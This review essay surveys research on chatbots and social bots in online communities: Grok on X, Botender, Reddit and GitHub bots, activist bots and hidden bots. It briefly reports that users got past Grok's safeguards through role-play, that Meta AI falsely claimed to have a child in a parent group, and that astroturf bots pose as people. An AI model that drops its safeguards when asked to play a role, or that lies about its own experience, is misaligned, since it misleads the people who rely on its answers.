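Since March 2025, anyone on X has been able to tag Grok, the chatbot from Elon Musk's company xAI, beneath a post and get a public reply. Bobek, Demirel and Pröllochs (2026), in *Asking Grok*, collected 169,137 such exchanges from the first three months. About 80% took place inside an existing thread. People mostly asked for information (36.6%) or whether something was true (17.8%). Another 12.5% wanted support in a debate or a verdict on one, and 9.9% wanted a joke. In the sample, 76.8% of users used Grok only once.

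*Fact-check?* (2026) examined 29,294 posts that users had asked Grok about and found that the median wait for an answer was 59 seconds. Community Notes, X's system of volunteer-written corrections, had displayed a note on just 3.3% of the same posts. But only 30.4% of Grok's answers named a source or gave a link. Bobek and colleagues cite research in which Grok's answers agreed with professional fact-checkers about 54% of the time, so reliable accuracy does not explain why people relied on it.

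Migliarini, Ercevik and colleagues (2026), in *@GrokSet*, compared Grok's posts with people's replies in the same threads across 182,707 conversations. Grok's posts received 8.3% fewer likes and 37.5% fewer replies. Migliarini and colleagues suggest that users will question the bot and argue with it but won't give it the approval they give each other, because it has no identity or reputation and writes in a neutral tone. Another explanation is that an answer to a question often ends the exchange, and Bobek and colleagues found that Grok's answers rarely reached anyone beyond the person who had asked.

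*Using Grok to Avoid Personal Attacks While Correcting Misinformation on X* (Caramancion, 2026) examined 100 replies that corrected false claims on heated subjects. People wrote half of them directly and called in Grok for the other half. Within a day, 72% of the direct corrections had drawn a personal attack, while none of the Grok corrections had. The sample is small, and people who call in a bot may differ from those who argue for themselves, or may pick different opponents. Still, it makes sense that insulting a chatbot is less satisfying than insulting a person.

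A post's author has no say in whether somebody tags Grok underneath it, and the person who does may not mean well. Bobek and colleagues classed 0.4% of the requests in their sample, about 700, as harassment. In one, a user asked Grok to define a word "for this idiot". Migliarini and colleagues found that users could get past Grok's safeguards by asking it to play a character or copy a hostile tone.

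### Why the receptions differed

Nobody varied these bots one feature at a time, so any explanation rests on comparing cases that also differ in size, purpose and country. Even so, the cases suggest that an invitation helps a good deal. BabyBot's host wanted it there and vouched for it when it malfunctioned by making up stories about it on stream. A bot can do without an invitation, since CommentRobert had none and many people still liked it enough to follow it. An invitation from one person also may not make a bot welcome to another. A user who tags Grok has invited it, but the person it corrects may not want it there.

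How much a bot's mistakes matter depends on its role. A bot that plays a baby can talk nonsense harmlessly because nonsense suits the part. The wrong answers in Symonds's group mattered because members wanted help and somebody had to clean up. The same role can also suit one post and not the next. CommentRobert's flippancy goes well under a post about a concert and badly under one about despair, and because it chooses posts at random, it will sometimes comment on the second kind.

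Being able to turn a bot off mainly helps the people who have that power. Each viewer of the Twitch channel could opt out of BabyBot. In Facebook groups, only administrators could turn the bot off, and they had to know the option existed. The parent who asked about schools could not turn it off. Chen and colleagues recommend that platforms give users an easy way to opt out of bots like CommentRobert.

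Of the four conditions, a false claim of experience seems the hardest for a community to forgive. Meta AI posted under its own name, in a group whose administrators could remove it, and replied to a question that nobody else had answered, but it falsely claimed to have a child. BabyBot's hunger was also fictional, but nobody was going to base a decision on it, whereas the parent might have chosen a school because of Meta AI's reply. Labels help members recognise a bot, but they don't make its claims about itself true, and a parent skimming for other parents' experiences may not check who wrote each reply.

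### Botender: letting members write the bot's instructions

Most communities use bots made by outside developers, who offer limited settings and rarely know the community, so these things are hard to get right. One study that Kuo and colleagues cite examined more than two thousand requests on a Reddit forum where people ask programmers for bots, and found that the programmers often struggled to understand what a community needed. Bots that a community builds itself can cause trouble too. On Wikipedia, bots that volunteers wrote to undo vandalism also put off new contributors.

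Kuo and colleagues built Botender to let the members of a Discord server shape an LLM bot together, without code. A member proposes a task by writing a trigger, which describes when the bot should act, and an action, which describes what it should do. In one server, the trigger was "Detect angry or aggressive language" and the action was instructions to behave like an old-time southern cowboy calming his horse. An LLM compares each new message with the triggers of all the tasks. If a trigger fits, a second LLM agent writes a reply following that task's action.

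A short instruction can look fine and still go wrong, and people may read it differently. For example, they may disagree about whether swearing at a video game counts as angry language. Botender therefore writes sample messages that are likely to expose problems and shows how the bot would answer them. It looks for three faults: wording that is too vague, wording that is too narrow, and side effects on the community, such as scaring off newcomers. For each kind of fault, one LLM finds a suspect phrase, another writes a message that might expose the fault, and a third checks whether the bot's reply shows the problem. A final LLM picks five examples to display.

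Members mark each reply as good or bad, which shows where they disagree, and they can discuss the proposal in a thread on their server. Anyone who edits the wording has to rerun the saved examples, in case the change has brought back an old fault. By default, a task needs three votes in favour before someone can switch it on, and members must judge at least one example before voting.

Kuo and colleagues showed 90 people a bot instruction with two sets of five examples, one from Botender and one of ordinary test messages, without telling them which was which. Most thought Botender's set revealed more ways to improve the instruction. The differences between individual examples were smaller. Botender's averaged 4.1 against 3.5 for revealing improvements, and 3.9 against 3.2 for being something people might disagree about.

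The team then ran Botender for five days on six Discord servers, including those of a group of close friends, a research lab and an indie band's fan community. The 31 participants made 137 proposals, saved 800 examples and switched on 69 tasks. The band's bot greeted fans in a fabulous but slightly sad way because the band plays sad country songs. Another group drew up a "gaslighting" bot as a joke but hesitated to approve it once they saw how it dismissed people's feelings. Participants' agreement that the bot reflected their community's needs and culture averaged 6.1 out of 7, and 30 of the 31 wanted to keep using Botender.

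Those figures make the system look somewhat better than it is, because each participant received $100 and had to create or edit a proposal every day, and every group had to switch on at least three tasks. The bot could handle only one message at a time and had no memory of the conversation. Several participants wanted it to follow whole discussions. One wanted it to block messages, but Kuo and colleagues expect other members to worry about giving it that power.

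The larger gap is the missing views of members who did not take part. All the participants were administrators or active members, and Botender's own channel is open only to administrators until they let others in. In the smallest server, all five members took part, so the bot's users had also written it. The largest server, a student club that runs hackathons, had 429 members. Six of them decided how the bot would treat everyone, and the evaluation did not include the views of the other 423.

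## How bots change the way human members talk to each other

BabyBot gave the regulars of one Twitch channel plenty to talk about, but the study had no comparison channel, so it is unclear whether they talked to each other more than they would have without the bot. Other researchers who have studied how bots affect conversation among people have reached conflicting conclusions, partly because they studied very different bots.

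### Reply bots and moderation bots on Reddit

The largest study, by John Lalor, Nicholas Berente and Hani Safadi, covers almost 70 million Reddit posts. They mapped who replied to whom among the human members of forums, or subreddits, where bots became more active between 2005 and 2019. Lalor (2025), in *Helper bots in online communities diminish human interaction*, describes the two kinds of bot they distinguished. "Reflexive" bots post or reply according to a fixed rule, and "supervisory" bots enforce a forum's rules and can delete posts or ban users. Roddel (2025), in *Bots increase online user engagement but stifle meaningful discussion, study shows*, gives WikiTextBot as an example of a reflexive bot. When a post linked to Wikipedia, it replied with a summary of the page.

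Four members of the gardening group can illustrate two of the network measures. Suppose that on Monday Ana and Ben reply to each other, and so do Cleo and Dev. This is direct reciprocity. On Tuesday Ana replies to Ben, Ben to Cleo, Cleo to Dev and Dev to Ana. This is generalized reciprocity, in which people reply to one member and get a reply from another. Each day has four replies, but on Tuesday everyone is in contact with two people instead of one.

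As reflexive bots became more active in a subreddit, its human members interacted with more people but had fewer back-and-forth discussions. Lalor attributes this to the bots' posts, which give strangers something to respond to, and to their replies, which cut into exchanges that two members might have had. The effect of the replies is harder to establish, because the record of a discussion does not show what members would have written if the bot had not replied.

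An earlier version of the study, *The Effect of Bots on Human Interaction in Online Communities* (Safadi, Lalor and Berente, 2021), reported that reflexive bots increased the depth of discourse. That sounds like the opposite of the later finding, but both could hold if depth refers to the length of a chain of replies, since ten people who each post once can make a deep thread with no back-and-forth.

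Preferential attachment, the tendency of people who already have many connections to gain more, was weaker where supervisory bots were more active, and the best-connected members had fewer connections than before. In the gardening group, a veteran who tells newcomers that plant sales belong in the weekly thread gets to know the people she corrects. If a bot deletes their posts and pastes in the rule instead, she doesn't meet them. She has more free time and the group depends less on her, but newcomers have one fewer regular to learn from.

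The team derived its predictions from theories of social exchange, then tracked the network of human members as bot activity rose. Comparing a forum with its own past rules out the explanation that bots simply gather in forums that were always impersonal. The comparison alone does not rule out explanations based on other changes that happened as bot activity rose. A growing subreddit, for example, may attract more bots and more strangers at the same time, and strangers have fewer long conversations. However, the two kinds of bot were associated with different changes in the network, which growth alone would not obviously produce.

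Reddit's bots have also changed since 2019. *Mapping the Reddit Bot Ecosystem* (2026), which traces openly automated accounts from 2005 to 2025, describes a shrinking population of bots and more automation run by Reddit itself. According to its discussion section, a platform-wide system cannot fit each community's norms as easily as an independent developer's bot can.

People may copy the way bots write. *A new sociology of humans and machines* (2024) describes research in which people who replied directly to Reddit's joke bots, such as haiku_robot, imitated the bots' mood and vocabulary, even though the accounts were obviously automated. This habit may not carry over to what people say to each other.

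### A bot that comments first

Unlike WikiTextBot, an LLM can react to what a post says. Yang Gao, Maggie Mengqing Zhang and Mikhail Lysyakov studied the Weibo bot CommentRobert, which they call CommentRobot, using more than 106,000 posts from January 2024. According to INFORMS's *Research Finds AI-Powered Bots Increase Social Media Post Engagement* (2025), a summary from the journal's publisher, posts with a comment from the bot received 23% more comments and 11% more likes. Much of the extra conversation was with other people, not the bot. The posters did not go on to post more often.

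The bot might have chosen posts that would have done well anyway. To address this, the researchers used instrumental variables, a statistical method that relies on differences in who got a comment that were unrelated to the post's appeal. They also ran an experiment with 348 active Weibo users, randomly assigning posts to have no comment, a comment from a person or a comment from the bot. Gies Business' *Platforms launch chatbots to help users 'socialize', but do they work?* (2025) reports that both kinds of comment led to more engagement than none, with no significant difference between them. An experiment of that size could miss a modest difference, but the result suggests that part of the bot's value came from giving a post any comment at all, which a person could have done equally well. Weibo mostly sent the bot to less active users, although posts by active users gained more from it.

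### AI agents in a student discussion

The most direct comparison comes from November 2026, when Chakraborty, You and Banerjee (2026), in *AI-human hybrid conversations*, invited 221 students on an American marketing course to discuss Thanksgiving memories for extra credit. The students posted under made-up names in nine threads. Three threads had only people, three had "generic" AI agents with no assigned character, and three had agents with personas based on the writing styles of real Reddit users. In the threads with AI, the software gave one of four agents a chance to reply after every two human comments. The agents were not labelled, but the consent form told everyone that AI might take part. Students had to post at least once and could come back over four days.

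| | No AI | Generic AI | Persona AI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Posted but got no reply | 63% | 27% | 21% |
| Comments per student | 2.0 | 2.0 | 2.2 |
| Posted a second time | 56% | 55% | 58% |
| Replies to other students, per student | 0.48 | 0.35 | 0.50 |
| Replies to the AI, per student | none | 0.32 | 0.27 |
| Similarity of students' posts | 0.40 | 0.30 | 0.31 |
| "Felt heard" (1 to 7) | 4.5 | 5.1 | 4.5 |

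Unanswered posts dropped sharply, mainly because the agents replied to about two thirds of the students. The students wrote about as much as they did without AI. In the generic threads, they sent each other roughly 26 replies in total, compared with 35 in the threads without AI, and sent another 24 to the agents. Replies to the agents may have displaced some replies between students, but a gap of nine replies across three threads is too small to rely on. The persona threads showed no sign of displacement, with 37 replies between students.

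Chakraborty and colleagues also found that students who got a reply within five minutes usually posted again, while most of those who got one later had already left. They conclude that agents keep people talking when they answer quickly. However, students had to stay for at least six minutes on their first visit, so those who got a reply within five minutes were still required to be there. The agents also did not raise the share of students who posted a second time.

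The students' own posts became more varied when agents were present. The similarity score comes from software that turns each post into a list of numbers representing its meaning and compares the posts in pairs, so a lower score means a wider range of ideas. Students in the human-only threads kept returning to football and Friendsgiving, a Thanksgiving meal with friends. With agents present, they wrote more about games, films and other holidays.

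A likely reason for this is that the agents drew people out by asking questions. About 68% of the generic agents' comments contained one. When one student recalled the family dog eating the holiday meal, an agent asked whether there was enough left to save dinner, and the student came back to finish the story. Variety in the agents' own comments does not explain the effect. When the researchers had agents continue 120 real Reddit threads, the agents' comments scored 0.54 for similarity without personas and 0.46 with them, compared with 0.23 for the people in those threads. The students' discussions included only three threads of each kind, however, so one early remark about football could steer a thread and noticeably shift the average.

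The simulated agents were also more polite than Reddit users, scoring around 0.03 for toxicity compared with 0.11. Chakraborty and colleagues leave open whether agents make the people around them more polite, and Thanksgiving memories are not a contentious topic. Students rated the discussions much the same in all three conditions, except for a higher "felt heard" score with generic agents.

### Rule-based bots in open-source projects

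Researchers can study the effects of bots over a longer period in open-source software projects, where volunteers work together in public for years. Shi and Gong (2026), in *When Bots Join the Team*, examined 2,991 projects on GitHub, a site where programmers share and review code, for two years before and after each adopted its first bot. The most common was Dependabot, which proposes updates to the outside code that a project relies on. These bots follow fixed rules and don't converse, unlike the LLM agents that now submit code themselves.

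Shi and Gong propose a three-step process. First, a bot regularly adds entries under its own name to the project's public record, for example by assigning a review to a particular person. People then learn what to expect, keep meeting the same collaborators and settle into distinct roles. As a result, they interfere with each other less and develop their own way of working.

The evidence fits parts of this chain. A score for how consistently the same people, excluding bots, took part from month to month rose from 0.22 in the year before adoption to 0.40 in the year after. Contributors also began to mention bots by name. "Conflict cascades", in which people repeatedly overwrite lines someone else has just changed, fell from 0.64 to 0.23 for each month a contributor was active. Projects also became less similar to others in the same programming language. Most of these measures changed sharply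 in the month of adoption.

Shi and Gong found that projects with more bot activity had fewer cascades, but the association nearly disappeared (from −0.354 to −0.015) once they accounted for how often the same people met and how much those people specialised. This is what one would expect if bots reduced conflict by changing how people organise themselves. The association between bots and distinctive projects hardly changed with the same adjustment, so something else must explain it.

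Every project in the sample adopted a bot, so we can't tell what would have happened without one. Conflict had been rising up to the month of adoption, and maintainers may have turned to a bot when conflict was at its peak and about to fall anyway. Shi and Gong reply that conflict fell below its earlier level and stayed there, but they present their results as associations.

Another problem is that some of the rise in returning contributors may come from projects that were only getting started. Cascade rates exist only for projects with active human contributors, and there were 2,383 of these in the year before adoption and 2,868 in the year after. About 600 projects seem to have had no recorded human activity in the year before adoption, but they still have a score for returning contributors, presumably zero.

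None of this measures how much people talk. Shi and Gong cite an earlier study of code-review bots that found that people discussed proposed changes less, even though projects accepted the changes faster. A bot that reports a failed test saves someone from writing a comment, and the team may work together better with fewer messages.

### Small groups with bots and robots

Small-group experiments allow firmer conclusions about cause, but in much more artificial situations. In *Network Engineering Using Autonomous Agents Increases Cooperation in Human Groups*, Shirado and Christakis (2020) had 1,024 people in 64 networks play a public-goods game, in which each player is tempted to leave others to contribute to something that benefits everyone. Cooperation usually declines in such games, but it rose from 60.4% to 79.4% when bots influenced who was connected to whom, using only information about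 their own part of the network. A 2017 experiment by the same pair also found that simple bots could help groups coordinate.

Robots can change a conversation by what they say. In *Vulnerable robots positively shape human conversational dynamics in a human–robot team*, Traeger, Sebo and colleagues (2020) had three people and a robot play a collaborative game, and found that the robot's social behaviour changed how the people talked with each other. *The Influence of Robot Verbal Support on Human Team Members* describes a less welcome effect in teams of two insiders, one outsider and a robot that verbally supported the outsider. The outsider spoke more, but the insiders gave the outsider fewer of the small signals of encouragement that listeners normally give. The effect may be weaker online, because an account in a chat window is easier to ignore than a robot in the room.

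### Why the results differ

A bot's effect on how members talk to each other depends largely on what would have happened without it. In the student threads, most people would have had no answer, so an agent's reply usually didn't take the place of a person's. The supportive robot, by contrast, did something that the insiders had already been doing themselves. WikiTextBot replied wherever it found a link, whether or not a member was about to reply. Meta's chatbot is supposed to wait an hour before answering an untagged question in a Facebook group, which at least gives people time to reply.

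Where a bot directs people's attention also matters. The generic agents' questions invited answers to the agents, and students replied to 31% of their comments, compared with 24% of the persona agents' comments. Students replied to each other more often in the persona threads. BabyBot's questions about other members had a similar effect. In the gardening group, "what did you plant?" brings the bot an answer, whereas "has anyone else tried Ben's trick with the eggshells?" might start a conversation with Ben. It would be easy to compare the two questions in an experiment.

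The same bot can seem to help or harm conversation depending on what is measured. A subreddit with busy reflexive bots looks livelier when measured by how many people each member has replied to, but shallower when measured by how many replies members got back. The most striking figure in the student experiment counts answers from agents and people equally. The extra comments on Weibo could be long conversations or one-word reactions.

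Some effects also appear only over time and in established groups. The Reddit study could detect the declining position of central members because it covered years of activity in communities that had such members. A four-day discussion among students with made-up names had no central members at the start.

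## Activist bots: recruiting, exposing and arguing for a cause

The operator of an activist bot sets out to change what people do, whereas the rule-based bots on Reddit and GitHub changed how people dealt with each other as a side effect of some other job. An activist bot may recruit volunteers, expose somebody's conduct or argue with opponents in public. *Protest Bots* calls such programs "bots of conviction" and suggests that they are today's equivalent of the protest songs of the 1960s.

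### Recruiting: Botivist

In the spring of 2015, Savage, Monroy-Hernandez and Hollerer tested whether bots could find volunteers for activists on Twitter (*Botivist*, 2015). Members of the Mexican Revolutionary Action Group, whom Vice describes as openly communist, helped polish the messages. The bots searched for people who had just tweeted the Spanish word for "corruption" or "impunity". They then addressed these people three at a time, in a single tweet, and asked them to work on the problem together, though the three might never have met.

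The bot sent another question only to people who answered. These questions came from a prepared list and included what people should change at home to fight corruption. Every account's profile identified it as a bot and had a picture of one.

The program assigned people at random to one of four styles of message:

- *Direct*: "Could we collaborate to brainstorm solutions to the problem of corruption?"
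- *Gain*: the same question, then "We might improve our cities!"
- *Loss*: the same question, then "If not, our cities might suffer!"
- *Solidarity*: the same question, with a second tweet that carried a saying such as "One for all, all for one!"

Between 26 April and 7 May the bots sent 376 of these calls, 94 in each style, so each style reached 282 people.

| Style | People who answered | Replies per 100 tweets sent | Answerers who kept to the topic |
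|---|---|---|---|
| Direct | 94 (33%) | 81 | 94% |
| Loss | 31 (11%) | 30 | 74% |
| Gain | 27 (10%) | 43 | 89% |
| Solidarity | 23 (8%) | 21 | 82% |
| All | 175 (16%) | 45 | 81% |

The number 81 appears twice in the table with different meanings, which helps explain why accounts of the study disagree. Bots using the direct style sent 252 tweets, including follow-up questions, and received 204 replies, or 81 per 100 tweets. One person could send several of those replies. Across all styles, 81% of the 175 people who replied offered relevant ideas or discussion.

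Vice reported that 81% of users responded to the direct approach, but only a third did. Data & Society (2015), in a post by the Botivist team, states that over 80% of the calls received at least one response, but no figure in the paper matches this. West Virginia University's *WVU researcher creates Twitter bot platform for activists* reports the 45% correctly but attributes the weaker results to bots with "human personas", which none of the bots had.

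The paper's on-topic percentages for the individual styles average about 88% when weighted by the number of people in each style, so either they or the overall figure of 81% must be wrong. The solidarity style's 21 replies per 100 tweets is also misleadingly low, because each message in that style took two tweets. Counting each pair as one message gives about 43 replies per 100 messages, the same as the gain style. The direct style's lead is clearest in the share of people who answered, which neither problem affects.

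Savage and colleagues had expected persuasion to help, because warning people of a loss works better than simply asking in face-to-face experiments, and activists have long used appeals to solidarity. They suggest that people tolerate or even respect a person with an obvious agenda but are suspicious of a bot with one. That is plausible, but no human sent the same four messages, so the comparison with people relies on older research in other settings. The gap between message styles is also surprisingly large for a difference of five or six words. Each style had its own Twitter accounts, so differences between the accounts may have contributed.

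The evidence that persuasive messages made people question the bots is weaker. More than 60% of the off-topic replies in the loss style used the word "bot", and many asked whether such programs should help solve social problems. But only about eight people in that style (26% of 31) went off topic, compared with about six in the direct style. One person declined to take part, saying they couldn't collaborate with bots because of a "cultural bias". Spanish speakers had reason to be wary, because the winning party in Mexico's 2012 presidential election had used more than 10,000 bots to swamp online discussion. Savage and colleagues warn that people elsewhere might react differently.

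The team compared the last 200 tweets each person had sent before the bot contacted them, to see how those who answered differed from those who didn't. Over half of the answerers' distinctive terms concerned activism, such as a hashtag for proposals against corruption. The people who ignored the bot talked more about leading politicians and the news, and only 6% of their distinctive terms concerned social causes. A small group of answerers was interested in online marketing, perhaps because they were used to automated messages. The team had built Botivist to reach casual supporters, but it seems to have drawn answers mostly from people who were already campaigning.

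The volunteers liked or retweeted each other's posts 493 times and the bots' posts 320 times. Nobody checked whether their ideas led to anything, and many were as general as a call for honesty and transparency.

The Data & Society post explains why activists might want bots. Recruiters spend a great deal of time on people who never join, and bots can test several appeals at once. Activists in some places also risk being murdered, and a bot could do the work that puts them in danger. But the post also cautions that people who risk their lives to report on organised crime tend to care visibly about their public, and such reports may lose force when they come from something that cannot care. Savage and colleagues worry that many recruiting bots would wear out people's sympathy, and propose that platforms tell each bot whom other bots have already approached.

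### Exposing: Rosie and the Gender Pay Gap Bot

A bot that exposes wrongdoing needs less from its audience, since it mainly has to publish facts that someone wants to go unnoticed. In 2016 three friends in Brazil raised money from 1,286 donors to build Rosie, which checks expense claims by members of Congress and flags suspicious ones. They named the project Operation Love Serenade after a popular Brazilian chocolate, a reference to a Swedish politician who lost her position after charging a Toblerone and other items to her party's credit card.

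For *Citizens and Their Bots That Sniff Corruption*, Odilla and Veloso (2024) interviewed 27 people from this project and a similar one, and found that public shaming was "Plan B" for both. Over five days in January 2017, volunteers checked Rosie's findings by hand. They sent the lower house 587 requests for information about 971 payments and got 62 answers. When they turned to the audit court and prosecutors, they learned that officials would not open a case for losses below 10,000 or 76,000 reais, depending on the type of case, so a member of Congress could overclaim modest sums with little risk.

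One of the founders then gave Rosie a Twitter account, which broke the group's own rule against naming politicians before giving them a chance to explain. Each post named the politician and the state, linked to the details of the claim and asked people to help check it. Some politicians responded at once, and some paid money back, but it is unclear how much of this was due to the tweets. In the one case that Odilla and Veloso describe, a politician repaid 727 reais for 13 meals claimed on a single day, but the press reported the repayment in 2016, before Rosie was on Twitter.

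The other project, Operation Supervised Politics, has produced more results. It calculates that politicians have repaid over 6.22 million reais because of its audits, and one went to jail. It relies much more on people, who have visited and photographed the addresses of suspected shell companies, and on coverage by Brazil's largest commercial television network. It also uses bots to collect data, but its founder refuses to automate everything, telling Odilla and Veloso, "I want the spectator to be on the field".

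Interest in Rosie faded, and although it had more than 40,000 followers, its posts drew few likes or comments, according to the World Bank's *Rosie the Robot*. Twitter's rules on automation stopped it from tagging politicians, and its makers believed this reduced the attention it got. It stopped posting on 10 November 2022. A few followers asked about its well-being, and one suspected that Twitter's new charges for bots were the reason it had stopped.

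The bot's makers were still in danger, although the Data & Society post had expressed hope that having a bot make the accusations might protect them. Some early members of the project kept their passports at hand and memorised escape routes. One thought somebody had followed him.

The copywriter Francesca Lawson and the software consultant Ali Fensome built the Gender Pay Gap Bot, which exposes British employers' pay gaps using the employers' own published figures. Since 2017, British organisations with more than 250 employees have had to report their gender pay gap, usually given as the difference between men's and women's median hourly pay. Fortune (2022) reported that on International Women's Day in 2022 the bot searched for employers' posts with the day's hashtag and reposted them with each employer's figure, whichever sex the gap favoured. Some employers deleted their posts and put up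 new ones.

Twitter blocked the pay-gap bot by lunchtime on its first run in 2021, after 900 tweets. The Big Issue (2022) describes how Fensome redesigned it to space out its posts and leave out the company's Twitter handle, so that it would not look like spam. Twitter's spam defences hampered Rosie and the pay-gap bot similarly, because a bot that accuses many people by name resembles one that pesters them. According to HR Dive, in 2023 the bot also showed how each employer's gap had changed since the year before, which gives readers some way to tell a poor employer from an improving one.

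*Bot Versus Humans* (Armstrong, Neal and colleagues, 2024) tested this kind of exposure in a survey experiment. Participants saw a company promote its commitment to equality, and then saw either a bot or a person criticize its pay gap. Criticism from either source worsened participants' view of the company and made them angrier. Being a bot seems to be less of a handicap here than it was for Botivist's persuasive messages, possibly because the pay gap figure is equally true whoever posts it.

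It isn't clear whether the bot has changed anyone's pay. Blundell found that the reporting law reduced the gender pay gap, initially £2.60 an hour, by 19%, mainly because men's pay grew more slowly. The study compared employers that had to report with employers that didn't, so it measures the effect of the law. The bot might add to that effect by shaming employers, but finding out would require comparing employers it named with similar ones it missed.

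The wording of an exposure also matters. In *Designing algorithms against corruption*, Starke, Kieslich and colleagues (2025) asked 1,331 people to choose between versions of messages modelled on those of an existing corruption-reporting bot. This conjoint survey varied six features at once to measure how much each affected people's choices: the type of injustice, its severity, anger, the politician's party, the politician's gender, and cues that action would make a difference.

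People were more willing to act when the message described severe corruption. They did not favour politicians of their own party or gender, which is encouraging for anyone running a bot that names people from all sides. But some common features had opposite effects on different audiences, so a message that motivates one group may put off another. The survey measured what people intended to do, and intending to protest is easier than protesting.

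Such messages may be worth testing before a bot sends thousands of them. CIPE's *How To Guide to Anti Corruption Messaging* reports that, of 27 anti-corruption messages researchers had tested in ten countries, 13 backfired or had some other unwanted effect. In Lagos, even messages about the government's progress against corruption made people more likely to pay a bribe in a game with real money. These were general campaigns, and a bot that names a specific politician and receipt may work differently.

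### Arguing: replies to racist abuse

Other activist bots reply to people directly, usually to get them to stop abusing somebody. *Tweetment Effects on the Tweeted* (2017), an influential early experiment by the political scientist Kevin Munger, tested this approach on white men who had used a racist slur to harass others on Twitter. Munger rebuked them from accounts that he controlled and called bots, reminding them that such language hurts real people. Some accounts appeared to belong to a white man and others to a black man, and some had many more followers than others. The men cut their use of the slur significantly when the rebuke came from a white man with many followers. They were apparently responding to disapproval from a well-connected member of their own group, so a bot that is open about being a bot can't have the same effect.

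Later experiments varied the message instead. Dominik Hangartner and colleagues (2021) replied to 1,350 Twitter users who had posted racist or xenophobic messages. Replies that appealed to empathy led people to delete somewhat more of their hateful posts and to write somewhat fewer over the next four weeks. Jokes and warnings about consequences had no consistent effect.

With an LLM, an activist can write a different reply to every hateful post. Dominik Bär, Abdurahman Maarouf and Stefan Feuerriegel tested this on 2,664 X users in *Generative AI may backfire for counterspeech* (2024). Some users received an LLM reply tailored to their post, and others received a standard message. Each reply either appealed to empathy or warned of the consequences. The standard warning reduced hate speech, but the tailored replies did not, and there were signs that they made it worse.

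The two experiments had different results for warnings, so neither message is reliable. The tailored replies failed, which is similar to the result in Botivist, where the plainest message also did best. Responding to what somebody wrote may give them more to argue with, but the experiment did not test that explanation, and LLMs have improved a great deal since 2024.

### What bots do to protest movements

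Experiments like these follow a few accounts under a researcher's control. In a real protest movement, bots run by many different operators post on every side, mostly without saying that they are bots, so researchers first have to identify them.

In *Social bots spoil activist sentiment without eroding engagement*, Li, Vásárhelyi and Vedres studied 201,010 tweets about Extinction Rebellion, a climate protest movement, from three weeks in late 2019. They scored accounts with Botometer, a public tool that uses more than a thousand features, such as when an account posts and whom it follows. They also trained their own models on accounts that earlier researchers had labelled as bots or people. They counted an account as a bot if its Botometer score passed a threshold and at least one of their best models also classified it as one. By this test, 44,121 of 93,499 accounts, nearly half, were bots.

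Requiring two methods to agree removes some mistakes, but not those that both methods make. Either method can mistake a campaigner who retweets all day, perhaps with a scheduling tool, for a bot. Suppose that 1,000 accounts use a hashtag and 100 of them are bots. A detector that catches 80 of the bots and wrongly flags 5% of the 900 people will flag 125 accounts, of which 45 are people. Li and colleagues acknowledge that they can't be sure about any single account. They got broadly the same results with looser and stricter thresholds, so the findings don't depend on the exact threshold, but this doesn't establish that the accounts above it were bots.

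Salge (2018), in *Understanding Bots in Social Movements*, found bots among the central actors in a political protest on Twitter. A researcher who didn't identify the bots would have mistaken software for some of the people leading the protest.

To measure how encountering a bot affects people, Li and colleagues compared 303 people who had replied to or quoted a bot with 184 similar people who had not. They looked at how each group's tweets changed between the 30 days before the encounter and the 30 days after.

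| What they measured | Change after an encounter with a bot |
|---|---|
| Tone of tweets | More negative, whichever kind of bot it was |
| Number of tweets | Up after political "astroturf" bots, down after other kinds |
| Support for the protests | No significant change |

Astroturf bots imitate a grassroots campaign. The "engagement" in the paper's title means support for the movement, which is the only sense in which engagement did not change. Among people who had encountered a bot, 9% moved towards neutrality and 7% switched sides, compared with 10% and 6% of those who had not.

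The change in tone depended on what people already thought. Those who were neutral about the protests turned the most negative, supporters less so, and opponents hardly changed. Li and colleagues suggest that bots may target people whose opinions are easier to move. But they scored tone with software that rates how positive or negative the words are, not what they are about, so a supporter who argues angrily with a climate denier's bot gets a negative score while defending the movement. "Spoil" in the title may therefore be too strong a word.

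The people who replied to bots also chose to do so, and comparing their tweets with their own earlier ones can't account for whatever led them to start an argument that week. A sample of 303 people is small for concluding, as the paper does, that slight effects on individuals add up to a profound one because there are so many bots.

The team also looked at bursts, when tweets on a topic suddenly increased. In three of four bursts, the number of tweets by bots helped to predict how many tweets people would post about half an hour later. The researchers conclude from this that bots drive heated discussions. However, bots react faster than people, so the same pattern would appear if both were responding to the same event, even if the people never saw the bots' tweets. The researchers accounted for retweets of major news outlets, but these cover only some of the events that prompt people to tweet.

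Results for the mood of a burst changed with the statistical method. In an earlier version of the study, *Social bots sour activist sentiment without eroding engagement* (Vedres, 2024), the bots' mood led people's mood. In the published version, people's mood mostly led the bots' mood. This reversal is a good reason to put little weight on these results, although the comparison of individuals came out the same in both versions.

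Li and colleagues checked part of their work against Black Lives Matter tweets from the start of the 2020 George Floyd protests and found a similar flow of messages between bots and people. They did not repeat the comparison of individuals on these tweets, so it remains unknown whether encountering a bot also made those protesters' tone more negative.

*How social bots shape the discourse of online activism* reports that bots used different tactics in Black Lives Matter and Extinction Rebellion. In Black Lives Matter, supportive bots linked the cause to values its audience already held, while hostile bots attacked the movement's legitimacy. In Extinction Rebellion, supportive bots tried to make the protests look legitimate and well attended, while hostile bots tried to shift attention between issues. Software helped sort the messages, and the abstract does not report how many people they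 convinced.

An Oxford thesis, *The role of automated agents in collective actions on social media*, examined the ties among human users during the Black Lives Matter protests. It identified clusters of bots with different motives and linked them to a decline in how closely people were connected. The effects differed depending on people's views of the movement. Subreddits with busy reply bots saw a similar decline, which would matter to a movement that needs its supporters to know and trust each other. As with the subreddits, though, growth may explain some of the decline, since a mass protest attracts many newcomers just when the bots are busiest.

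## Bots that pass as people, and how members find them out

Li and colleagues used detection software to help decide which accounts in the climate protests were bots. Members of a forum or social network can usually judge an account only by its posts and profile. Most of the time they assume a person is behind it, so they answer its messages, accept its friend requests and take its recommendations as somebody's opinion.

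### What early hidden bots exploited

Before LLMs, a bot could benefit from this assumption without writing well, or at all. On aNobii, a social network for book lovers, members listed what they had read and left messages on each other's pages. In 2009 researchers at the University of Turin began running a program that visited members' pages every couple of weeks to collect data. Its account, named lajello, had an empty profile. In July 2010 the site started recording visits in a guestbook that each page's owner could read, so members noticed repeated visits from a stranger. *People are Strange when you're a Stranger* (Aiello, Deplano and colleagues, 2014) reports that 1,263 members wrote lajello 2,435 public messages, about 2,000 of them before lajello had written to anyone.

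The messages came in bursts after each round of visits and almost stopped when the team paused the program for seven months. Members seem to have returned visits the way people return greetings.

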